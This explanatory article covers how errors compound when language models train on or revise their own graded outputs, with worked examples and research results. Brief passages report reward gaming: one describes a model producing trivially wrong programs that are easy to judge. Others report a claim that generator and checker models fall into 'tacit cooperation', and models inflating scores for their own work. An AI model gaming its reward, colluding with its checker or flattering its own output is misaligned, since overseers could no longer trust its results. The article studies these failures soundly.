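# Error reinforcement in self-improvement loops without outside checks

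## How a model learns from its own output

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on its own outputs after they have been selected or graded in some way. Engineers have studied versions of it since the 1960s. It now matters most for language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because they can write millions of practice answers, while human grading is slow and expensive. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, about three quarters of them from 2026.

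A model that marks its own work may mark a mistake as correct, learn from it, and repeat it with more confidence in the next round. This happens in some cases, but in others the model still improves through the same few steps.

### One pass round the loop

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (roughly a short word or part of one), and a program draws from those probabilities, so ten runs on one question can give several different answers. In a self-improvement loop, the model answers each question in a batch several times, and a grader scores every answer. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make answers with good scores more likely. The updated model answers a new batch, and the process repeats for as many rounds as the engineer allows.

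*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, divides any such method into a source of data, a reward function, and an algorithm that uses both to update the weights. The algorithm takes the scores as given, so errors in the reward function can carry through to the weights. The proxy reward is the score the loop optimises, and the true reward is the score a perfect checker would give. Where they differ, the update follows the proxy. A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. In a self-rewarding loop, the reward comes from the model's own judgement, the agreement among its answers, or its confidence, so each update can change the grader as well as the answers.

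### Who grades, and what changes

In their survey, Chen and colleagues sort self-improving systems by what the loop changes and who validates the change. The simplest kind filters the model's answers and fine-tunes the model on those that pass. In STaR, an early method of this type, the model writes out its reasoning, a program checks each final answer against an answer key, and the model trains on the attempts that were correct. Self-Verified Distillation, a more recent method in the survey, starts from questions without answers and replaces the key with the model's own verdict, but otherwise follows the same procedure. An answer treated as correct in training without outside confirmation is called a pseudo-label.

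Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected answers, by making them less likely. The reward can come from a program that compares answers with a key, from the model acting as a judge, or from agreement among the model's own samples. Majority voting, for example, rewards every answer that matches the most frequent one.

Critique and revision requires no training. The model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, as in Self-Refine and Reflexion, two systems from 2023. Errors do not carry over to later sessions unless someone trains the model on the revised text.

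In other loops, the model writes the problems as well as solving them. In R-Zero, a challenger poses tasks at the edge of a solver's ability, and both start from the same base model. Errors can then enter through a badly posed problem or a bad solution, so designers often add a data gate, a filter that selects which model-written tasks join the training pool.

An agent (a model that works through tools over many steps) can also write down lessons or procedures for later runs to read. The model's weights stay fixed, but mistakes can last longer than with any other method. An engineer can roll back a bad weight update, as Chen and colleagues point out, but a corrupted procedure in a shared library reaches every agent that loads it.

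### Grading on a curve: GRPO

The reinforcement-learning method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, works rather like marking on a curve. An answer's score counts only in comparison with the other answers to the same question. Write $\mu$ for the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. An answer with reward $r$ then has the advantage

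$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic version, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a faulty step inside a successful answer gets as much credit as a sound one.

Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24, which is 408, and gives eight answers: 408 twice, 398 five times and 418 once. If the answers are graded against an answer key, the two correct ones each receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If the model instead grades its own answers and accepts only 398, five answers receive the reward, the mean rises to 0.625 and the standard deviation rises to 0.484.

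| Answer | Times given | Reward from the key | Advantage | Reward from the model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (correct) | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.29 |
| 398 | 5 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 418 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.29 |

The sampled answers and the formula are the same in both cases, but self-grading trains the model away from the correct answer. Filtering with the same bad grades would have a milder effect. The model would still train on 398, but 408 would be left out of training rather than penalised. *DeepSeekMath* notes that its filtering method does not penalise rejected answers.

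The denominator also increases the advantage of rarely rewarded answers. When only one answer in eight earns a reward, its advantage rises to 2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that such low-variance questions can be the hard ones, where a rare success is a strong training signal. A rare false positive on a hard question therefore gets the same large advantage.

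If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. An answer key therefore cannot help with a question that the model gets wrong in every sample. Similarly, if a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself and all its answers are 398, training on that question no longer pushes it toward or away from 398.

GRPO has two mechanisms that limit how much a model changes during training. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set range in one update, and a penalty discourages the model from producing text very different from a reference model's. Neither mechanism tests whether an answer is right. In the version of GRPO that runs in repeated rounds, the current model replaces the reference model at the start of each round, so the penalty keeps the model close to its state at the end of the previous round.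 *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, states that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

### What counts as an outside check

An outside check is a signal about correctness that does not come from the model being trained. Examples include an answer key, the result of running a program, a proof checker and a person's judgment. Any of these can be wrong. For example, a program that compares text may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", a false negative of the kind Gupta and Joshi describe. Such errors do harm, but they don't come from the model's own estimate of the answer.

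In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, under which the feedback signal should lie outside the model's internal representations, follow causally from what the model did, and be hard for the model to manipulate. In their system, the signal was the amount of disk space freed by model-written code, which can be measured without judging the code itself.

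A second model used as a judge meets the plain definition of an outside check, since it is not the model in training, but it may not help. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010), which describes NELL, a program that read the web and collected facts, gives the relevant arithmetic. If two components make unrelated errors, the chance that both err is the product of their error rates, so two that are each wrong 10% of the time are wrong together 1% of the time. If they learned the same misconception from similar data, they can both be wrong together 10% of the time. Dodgson and colleagues go further and claim that a generator paired with a checker model tends to slide into "tacit cooperation", but their paper takes this as a premise and cites their own earlier work for it.

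When a model writes both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. Suppose a model is asked for a function that returns the median of a list, and it wrongly takes the lower of the two middle values when the list has even length. It may then write a test that expects the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to be 2. The program runs and passes the test, but only because the test compares the model's code with the model's own mistaken expectation.

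Proof checkers are the strictest of all these tools and have a similar gap. Lean, a widely used one, checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is a faithful translation of the intended problem. If a model translates a problem into Lean and adds a condition no number can meet, it can then prove the result easily, because the statement no longer applies to any number.

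Whether a check counts as "outside" is best judged separately for each error, because a check helps only with the mistakes it could catch. People who agree on the definition above can still disagree about whether a particular loop has an outside check.

### A wrong label, fed back

The basic mechanism can occur in a program much simpler than a language model, such as one that sorts citrus fruit by weight. Suppose a person has labelled two mandarins, at 60 and 80 grams, and two oranges, at 160 and 180 grams. The program averages each kind, getting 70 and 170 grams, and sets its cut-off at the midpoint, 120 grams. The further a fruit's weight is from the cut-off, the higher the program's confidence in its label. The program is then given three unlabelled fruit, all large mandarins, weighing 140, 116 and 110 grams in that order. After labelling each one, it treats its own label as true and recomputes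 the averages.

The 140-gram mandarin is 20 grams over the cut-off, so it is counted as an orange. That lowers the orange average to 160 grams and the cut-off to 115. The 116-gram mandarin, which the original cut-off would have sorted correctly, is now counted as an orange too. This lowers the cut-off to 109.5, so the 110-gram mandarin is also counted as an orange, and the cut-off falls to 105.6. The first mistake has led to two more, and its wrong label is more secure because the 140-gram mandarin is now more than 34 grams over the cut-off.

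Feeding the program's labels back into it can improve the cut-off as well as worsen it, and the order of the fruit matters a good deal. If the 110-gram fruit comes first and the 116-gram one second, both get correct labels, the mandarin average rises, and only the 140-gram fruit is mislabeled. If the fruit comes in the unlucky order but a person corrects the first label, the cut-off jumps to about 132 grams and the program sorts the other two correctly by itself.

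### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias before language models

*Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) compares a machine that learns to detect a pattern from a teacher with one that uses its own output in place of the teacher. Only the machine with a teacher converges to the best possible detector, but Scudder concluded that the other performs almost as well in any practical case.

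Researchers in language processing took up the idea in the 1990s and called it bootstrapping. They trained a model on a few labelled examples, used it to label more, and then trained again. David Yarowsky used this method in 1995 to distinguish the senses of a word. Its characteristic failure, in which labelling errors accumulate from round to round, became known as "semantic drift".

Carnegie Mellon's NELL provides an unusually clear record of error reinforcement. The program started with 10 to 15 examples for each of 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and retrained its components on the facts it had accepted, which it never withdrew. Over 67 days it accepted 242,453 facts, and human judges then checked a random hundred from each third of the run. Estimated precision was 90% in the first third, 71% in the second and 57% in the last. The number of new facts fell only from about 88,500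 to 76,100, so the drop in precision would have been hard to detect from volume alone. Easy facts probably run out first, which may explain part of the decline. NELL also had some supervision, since a person approved its inference rules. But one chain of errors can be traced to its filing "Internet cookies" under baked goods. NELL had read "I deleted my Internet cookies", so when it read "I deleted my files", it concluded that files were probably baked goods too. "It started this whole avalanche of mistakes," Tom Mitchell, who led the project, told a reporter in an article reproduced on the blog Moral Machines (2010). As an outside check, the team began scanning for errors for a few minutes every two weeks, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*.

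The term pseudo-label comes from work on images. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, trained a neural network on a few labelled handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, treating the network's most probable class for each unlabelled digit as its true label. With 600 real labels, the error rate on new digits fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee showed that the method amounts to penalising uncertainty. This helps when the classes form separate clusters with few cases in between, because a class boundary that moves away from crowded regions then tends to settle in the gap between clusters. Lee gave the pseudo-labels no weight at first and raised it gradually, since too much weight disturbed learning even from the real labels.

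The term "confirmation bias" entered this literature as a name for a problem described in *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017). A network that is both teacher and student generates targets, which may be wrong, and then learns from them. If those targets count for too much, they keep the network from learning new information. The paper's solution was a steadier teacher, made by averaging the student's weights over time. On photographs of house numbers with only 250 labels, this cut the error rate to 4.35%, compared with 27.77% for training on the labels alone. The method used no extra labels, so a better-designed loop can improve results a lot without more outside checking.

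Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define confirmation bias as a network's overfitting to its own incorrect labels, which raises its confidence in them and makes them harder to correct. They tested pseudo-labelling, which trains a network on its own predictions, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 4,000 real labels, the plain method had an error rate of 11.40%. Blending pairs of pictures and their labels, which makes a network less confident in its predictions, reduced the error rate to 7.16%. With 500 real labels, the error rate with blending was 32.10%. A training batch of 100 pictures then contained one real label on average, and Arazo and colleagues proposed guaranteeing a minimum number in every batch.

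### What the evidence has to settle

The precedents from these older systems are hard to apply to language-model loops. The image classifiers chose from a fixed set of classes and always trained on some real labels. A language model can give any answer, and some of its loops use no real labels.

True performance in a self-improvement loop can rise, plateau or collapse, meaning that it falls sharply while the proxy reward stays high or keeps climbing. Telling these outcomes apart requires measuring the model against an outside check, even if training never uses one, over enough rounds for a late decline to show. Any gain may be sharpening, in which the model only moves probability towards answers it already favours. This raises the score where the favoured answer is right and entrenches the error where it is wrong.

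In mathematics and code, researchers can usually run the loop without outside checks, then score the results against an answer key or tests. Essays and advice mostly have no answer key, and the judge used to measure the results may favor the same qualities as the judge used in training.

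## Measuring whether a model can judge its own answers

A self-rewarding loop can help only if the model's grading favours right answers over wrong ones. Researchers can measure this before training starts, using a set of questions with an answer key. The model answers the questions, grades its own answers and keeps the ones it grades well. Researchers then use the key to check whether the kept answers are correct more often than the full set.

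### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this comparison its usual definition. Write $J$ for the model's accuracy and $J_{\text{kept}}$ for its accuracy after it has filtered or reweighted its answers according to its own grades. The generation-verification gap is the difference, and the relative gap divides that difference by the room left for improvement:

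$$\text{gap} = J_{\text{kept}} - J \qquad\qquad \text{relative gap} = \frac{J_{\text{kept}} - J}{1 - J}$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a question and 40 of them are right. It accepts 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 answers it accepts, 60% are right, up from 40% in the original set, so the gap is 20 points. Wrong answers made up 60% of the original set, so the relative gap is 20/60, or one third.

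It helps to split the judge's behaviour into two rates. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy, $a$ the share of right answers it accepts and $b$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

In the example, $a$ is 75% and $b$ is 33%. The denominator is the share of all answers that the model accepts, so the gap is positive whenever $a$ is larger than $b$. A judge can therefore accept many answers or few and still be useful, as long as it rejects a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

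The share of correct verdicts is a much worse guide. A model that solves 90% of its problems and accepts everything it writes gives the correct verdict 90% of the time, but its gap is zero. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem across 37 models and recommends verifier gain, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In a test with 144 pairings of a solver and a judge, verifier gain predicted how much accuracy rose when the solver kept trying until the judge accepted an answer.

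Pooling answers across questions can overstate how well a model judges its own answers. Suppose a model gets nine out of ten answers right on an easy question and one out of ten right on a hard question. If it accepts all its answers to the easy question and rejects all its answers to the hard one, accuracy rises from 50% across all answers to 90% among the accepted ones, even though the model has only identified which question was hard and has not separated right answers from wrong ones on either question. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by filtering within each question and then averaging over questions, and they compute the relative gap the same way.

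Researchers can also use the gap to predict the result of one round of filtering and fine-tuning. If the trained model reproduced the filtered answers perfectly, its accuracy would rise by exactly the gap. Comparing accuracy before and after training is less reliable, because a model can score higher just by learning the benchmark's answer format.

### The 2024 measurements

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had each model grade every answer. They used base models, which have been through pretraining on large amounts of text but not through later training to follow instructions. They compared three kinds of grading:

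- In multiple-choice grading, the score is the probability the model gives to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect".
- In scored grading, the model writes a short justification and then gives a mark, either from 1 to 10 or simply correct or incorrect.
- In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs, and the winners go on to the next round.

The Qwen-2 models gave these results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when they scored their own answers from 1 to 10 and kept the high-scoring ones. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, or weights.

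| Model size | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The plain gap hardly changes above the smallest size, but the larger models have fewer errors left to remove, so the relative gap keeps growing. Song and colleagues report that the relative gap rises steadily with pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in pretraining. The Llama-2 and Yi-1.5 families follow the same pattern, and the seven Qwen-1.5 models follow it with one dip. The pattern is less dependable in models trained further after pretraining, and it disappeared in the instruction-tuned Qwen models they tried.

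They also concluded that the smallest models cannot improve themselves, because their gaps were zero or negative under nearly all methods. For the smallest Qwen-2 model, however, the gap ranged from −6.6 to +4.6 points under multiple-choice grading, depending on the cut-off, and stayed below one point when the model wrote out a justification. A small model may therefore have some ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones, but an engineer who picked the wrong cut-off would make the training data worse.

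Grading with written justifications was more stable for larger models too. With multiple-choice grading, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model lost up to 5.6 points, while every method that used scores gave it a small gain. However, the most common mark was 10 out of 10 for every model whose marks Song and colleagues plotted. This is an instance of self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to overrate its own work.

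### Which tasks allow self-grading

The gap was close to zero on trivia. Song and colleagues tested models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a factual dataset. The Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% of them correctly. No model in any family gained as much as one point from grading its own answers, and several lost accuracy.

The likely reason is that recalling a fact and checking it draw on the same knowledge. A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer and then approve it, because the answer itself contains no sign of the mistake. In a sudoku grid, however, anyone who knows the rules can find a repeated digit without knowing how to solve the puzzle.

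Even so, most models could not use this advantage on 4-by-4 sudokus, where each row, column and two-by-two block must contain the digits 1 to 4. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and self-grading added 17 percentage points, almost tripling its accuracy. Self-grading raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters from 1.7% to about 7%. Smaller models gained almost nothing, as did two of the other 70-billion-parameter models. Song and colleagues suggest that these models could not check sudokus well because they had seen few checked sudokus in pretraining, though plenty of checked mathematics.

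Lu and colleagues found a similar division across nine benchmarks. Judging helped most on school mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles, and less on questions about science, social science and common sense. It also helped less on matrix multiplication, where checking the answer mostly means redoing the calculation.

More recent work complicates the result for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. This gap usually closed with more exposure, so it mainly affected facts that were only partly learned. Commercial models showed the same pattern. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, but when shown possible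 scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

Those rates probably don't apply to the model's own answers, because the experimenters supplied the incorrect scores, whereas a model's own wrong answer is one it already found plausible. If they did apply, keeping only the accepted answers would raise the model's accuracy from 50% to 87%. The result suggests that the trivia finding depends on how well a model has learned the facts, but it doesn't overturn that finding, because Davidson and colleagues did not test whether models could improve by selecting among their own answers. Song and colleagues also reported trivia results only for multiple-choice grading, their least stable method.

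A reader can check a mathematical proof line by line, but a plausible proof can hide a gap that is hard to see. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026), a benchmark, tests whether models can find errors in model-written proofs and compares their reasons with those of experts. On the strict score, which also requires a sound reason for each rejection, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected only 55.8% of the flawed proofs. Several other models accepted far too many flawed proofs. Models with stronger general reasoning were not reliably better at checking proofs.

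### Why a better model's errors are harder to catch

When a model that grades its own answers improves, both its answers and its grading change. Song and colleagues separated the two effects by having models grade each other's answers. The gap was larger when a more capable model graded the same answers, and smaller when the same judge graded a more capable model's answers.

Part of that second effect could arise simply because a better answerer leaves fewer errors to filter out. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked for this by measuring judges' mistakes on right and wrong answers separately, using 15 models and 12 benchmarks. As the answerer became stronger, the share of right answers that judges accepted rose only slightly, but they caught a substantially smaller share of its wrong answers, so the errors were in fact harder to detect. A weak model may make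 a slip in arithmetic, while a strong model is more likely to produce a coherent solution that goes wrong at one step.

On hard problems, judges rejected more right answers, but the number of wrong answers they caught did not change consistently. This hurts a self-improvement loop, because the model can learn the most from the rare right answers to hard questions.

These findings raise doubts about how far the 2024 scaling trend extends. Lu and colleagues found that newer reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, gained almost nothing from grading their own answers, while older models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something. They suggest that the newer models already check their work while solving, which would leave little for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for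 the older families.

Another explanation is that a judge tends to accept reasoning that resembles its own. In the same experiments, the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, gives a more recent example. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, the verdict was unanimous in 93.4% of cases, which left little basis for ranking the proofs. Critiques from a different model would rank a correct proof above an incorrect one about 85–90% of the time.

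### A capability threshold

The 2024 study measured gaps mainly on base models from before reasoning training became common. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, June 2026) tested how much a gap helps in training. It used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver must work out who is who. Adding people makes a puzzle harder, and every puzzle has one solution that a program can check.

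The models were instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3. Each wrote eight answers to every training puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. An answer counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and bad if at least 60% were unfavourable, and the rest were dropped. Qi and colleagues also tried other cut-offs. Training then made the good answers more likely relative to the bad ones. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight. The table compares the best result from one round of self-grading with the result from grading against an answer key.

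| Model size (billions) | Before training | Self-graded | Graded with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 12 | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing, and at three of the four cut-offs it got worse, because its filter was close to random. On a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it accepted 16 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. Qi and colleagues estimate that a model needs to solve roughly 30% of these puzzles before its grading provides more signal than noise. That figure comes from a few models on one kind of puzzle, and they point to other studies in which models of 1.5 or 3 billion parameters did improve. The threshold therefore has to be found separately for each task. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model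 judged answers correctly 81–89% of the time on competition mathematics but only 53–60% of the time on Knights and Knaves.

Self-grading gave the models only limited gains on the harder puzzles. On puzzles with six to eight people, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 10.3% to 17.5% after one round, and its best result from any schedule of self-graded rounds was 20.8%. Replacing the last round with one graded by the answer key raised accuracy to 30.2%. One reason is that the loop mostly made the model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. Before training, at least one of 32 sampled answers was right for 78.0% of all the test puzzles. After one round the figure was 77.4%, although accuracy on a single try had risen by almost ten points.

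### Training the judge

If poor judgement limits a model's improvement, an engineer can train the model to judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. One copy was rewarded for solving problems, and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Each training batch for the second copy held equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that it could not succeed by always giving the same verdict.

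The first three numeric columns show how accurately the models judged solutions written by another model. The last two show their average accuracy at solving problems from six benchmarks.

| Model size (billions) | Judging, before | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
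| 3 | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training to solve problems did little to improve judging in the two smaller models, and made one of them worse at it. Training to judge improved judging in all three models and produced solvers about as good as those trained to solve. Alternating between the two produced the best solvers at the smallest and largest sizes, with the largest model scoring 40.3%. The difference in judging was smallest in the largest model, where training to solve helped nearly as much as training to judge, so it may not hold for much larger models.

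The judges also wrote shorter solutions. The largest judge averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 for the copy trained to solve. The paper attributes the difference to fewer empty checks, passages in which a model appears to review its work but doesn't affect the answer. If many checks are empty, the phrase counts of Lu and colleagues are weaker evidence that reasoning models have already caught the errors they can catch.

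This still depends on an outside check, because an answer key supplied the labels for the judging task. Other recent methods also depend on one. *FABSVer* (2026) describes a common approach in which a model learns to solve problems and judge answers together, and known answers determine both rewards. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), the model first critiques a solution with the reference solution in view, then learns to produce similar critiques without it. *V1* (2026) trains a model to write code and compare pairs of its own programs. According to the paper, if the judge trains on pairs in which both programs are wrong, the model may start to write empty or trivially wrong programs, presumably because they are easy to judge. The method therefore uses only pairs with at least one correct program, and finding those takes an outside check.

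A judge trained on questions with answer keys might then grade questions that have none. That would make a limited supply of labels much more useful, but researchers would need to measure whether the judge's skill carries over to the new questions.

### Estimating the gap before starting a loop

A small labelled sample is enough for a first estimate:

1. Choose questions like those the loop will use, including hard ones, and keep them out of training. Get the correct answers from a key, a program or a person.
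2. Sample several answers to each question with the same settings the loop will use.
3. Have the model grade them with the loop's own grading prompt, without showing it the correct answers. The wording matters: in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, changing the prompt moved the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter judge on Knights and Knaves from 68% to 90%.
4. For each question, compare accuracy before and after filtering, then average the differences. If the model rejects every answer to a question, count the gap there as zero, as Zhou and colleagues do.
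5. Record the shares of right and wrong answers accepted, and look at easy and hard questions separately.

Anyone who tries several prompts or cut-offs should choose between them on one half of the sample and measure the gap on the other, because otherwise the winner will look better than it is. Requiring an answer to pass more than one kind of grading can also help. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, Song and colleagues found a gap of 5.5 points when answers had to pass three graders, compared with 4.7 for the best grader alone.

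A hundred answers are too few to show that a weak judge is better than chance. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the difference between the two acceptance rates has a margin of error of about 20 points. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones, a difference of ten points, so that sample alone could not show it was better than chance. About 200 answers of each kind reduce the margin to ten points, and 800 reduce it to five. These figures assume the answers are independent. Several answers to one question tend to share the same mistake, so adding questions helps more than adding answers to the same questions.

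If the gap is near zero or negative, training on the model's own grades has no clear benefit. If it is positive, it applies only to the starting model on questions like those in the sample. After one round of training, the same Gemma model accepted 31 of 50 right answers and 9 of 50 wrong ones, a great improvement, though the puzzles came from its training set. By contrast, when Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. An engineer can't predict from the initial estimate which of these will happen, so each new version of the model needs a fresh measurement on its own answers.

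## Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer

In a critique-and-revise loop, a model uses its judgement to rewrite its own answer, often several times, rather than to select training data. Revision can make an answer worse, whereas filtering can only drop it.

### Where repeated revision settles

Let $a$ be the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Suppose each round of revision spoils a share $c$ of the right answers and repairs a share $f$ of the wrong ones. Accuracy after the round is then

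$$a_{\text{next}} = a(1-c) + (1-a)f$$

Accuracy stops changing once the model spoils as many answers as it repairs, which happens at

$$a^{*} = \frac{f}{f+c}$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and each round of revision spoils 5% of its right answers ($c$) and repairs 15% of its wrong ones ($f$). The first round spoils four answers and repairs three, so accuracy falls to 79%. The next two rounds bring it to 78.2% and 77.6%, and it eventually settles at 75%. Accuracy falls because the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones, which outweighs a repair rate only three times the spoiling rate. If the model had started at 60%, the same rates would have raised accuracy to 63% in the first round and then towards 75%.

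A round of revision improves accuracy only if $f/c$ is larger than $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the share of answers that were right before the round, $f$ is the share of wrong answers the model repairs, and $c$ is the share of right answers it spoils. The repair rate must be more than four times the spoiling rate if the model starts out right 80% of the time, and more than nineteen times if it starts out right 95% of the time. An engineer can measure both rates by running one round on a labelled sample.

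In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an equivalent formula and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. Their prompt only repeated the question. Rates measured in a single round closely predicted accuracy over five rounds, and changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy. If the loop uses an answer key to keep every right answer unchanged, $c$ is zero and accuracy rises towards 100%.

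The formula assumes that both rates stay constant. If the model repairs its easy errors first, $f$ falls and accuracy settles lower than the first round suggests. If it spoils correct answers on only a few questions, accuracy settles higher.

### The dispute over self-correction

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues popularised this loop of criticism and revision in *Self-Refine* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 worked examples of specific criticism, such as advice to replace a slow loop in a program with a formula, and ran up to four rounds on seven tasks. Scores rose by about 20 points on average. For dialogue, the preference score for GPT-4's replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%.

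Self-revision barely improved results in mathematics. GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. The gain exceeded five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) then tested having the model decide for itself whether to keep an answer. They used GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. For the last column of the table, they used an answer key to stop the revision as soon as the answer was right.

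| Model | Test | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | Stopped by the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The GPT-4 rows come from only 200 questions per test, so differences of two or three points may be chance. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards another plausible option. Changing the wording made GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fall less, but no prompt they tried raised it. The gains in the last column also call for caution, because telling the model to try again on a multiple-choice question rules out one option.

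Huang and colleagues made two further objections to earlier successes. First, revision uses as much computing as generating several answers, so it should be compared with other methods that use the same amount. On GSM8K, copies of one model that criticised each other's solutions scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Second, some gains came from a poor initial prompt. In one Self-Refine task, which required a text containing a long list of given concepts, revision had raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. With clearer initial instructions, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

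### Scores that rise while quality stalls

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on translation, mathematics and writing with required words. It measured how far a model's score for its own work exceeded the true quality over ten rounds of revision. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Translation has no single right answer, so a model can keep finding apparent improvements.

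On translations from Yoruba, scored from −25 to 0, GPT-4 initially rated its own work 8.06 points higher than a human rater did. After ten rounds of criticism and revision, the difference was 14.6 points. Gemini's went from 9.62 to 17.6. The human scores did not measurably improve for either model, though the text became more fluent according to an automatic measure.

One sentence was about mice that no longer had diabetes, but GPT-4 wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it, which reverses the meaning. Two revisions changed little more than the first word and the final verb. GPT-4 raised its own score for the sentence from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both before and after the revisions.

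The human evidence is limited because only one graduate student rated the translations, 50 per model at the start of the run and 50 at the end. The acceptance rule explains part of the growing difference, because keeping a revision only when its score rises favours scores that are too high by chance, but a real loop would select its output the same way. In a separate test without this rule, the models paraphrased another system's translations and rated the paraphrases as improvements, although quality had fallen.

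In 2026, *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* found the same pattern in reasoning. Qwen3-8B attempted hard problems and criticised its own solutions for up to 20 rounds, stopping when it accepted one. When it had not been trained as a critic, the scores it gave its solutions rose from round to round while its accuracy stalled. On science questions it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, it got 1.5% right without criticism and 2.1% with its own. A critic trained with reference solutions raised this to 21.0%.

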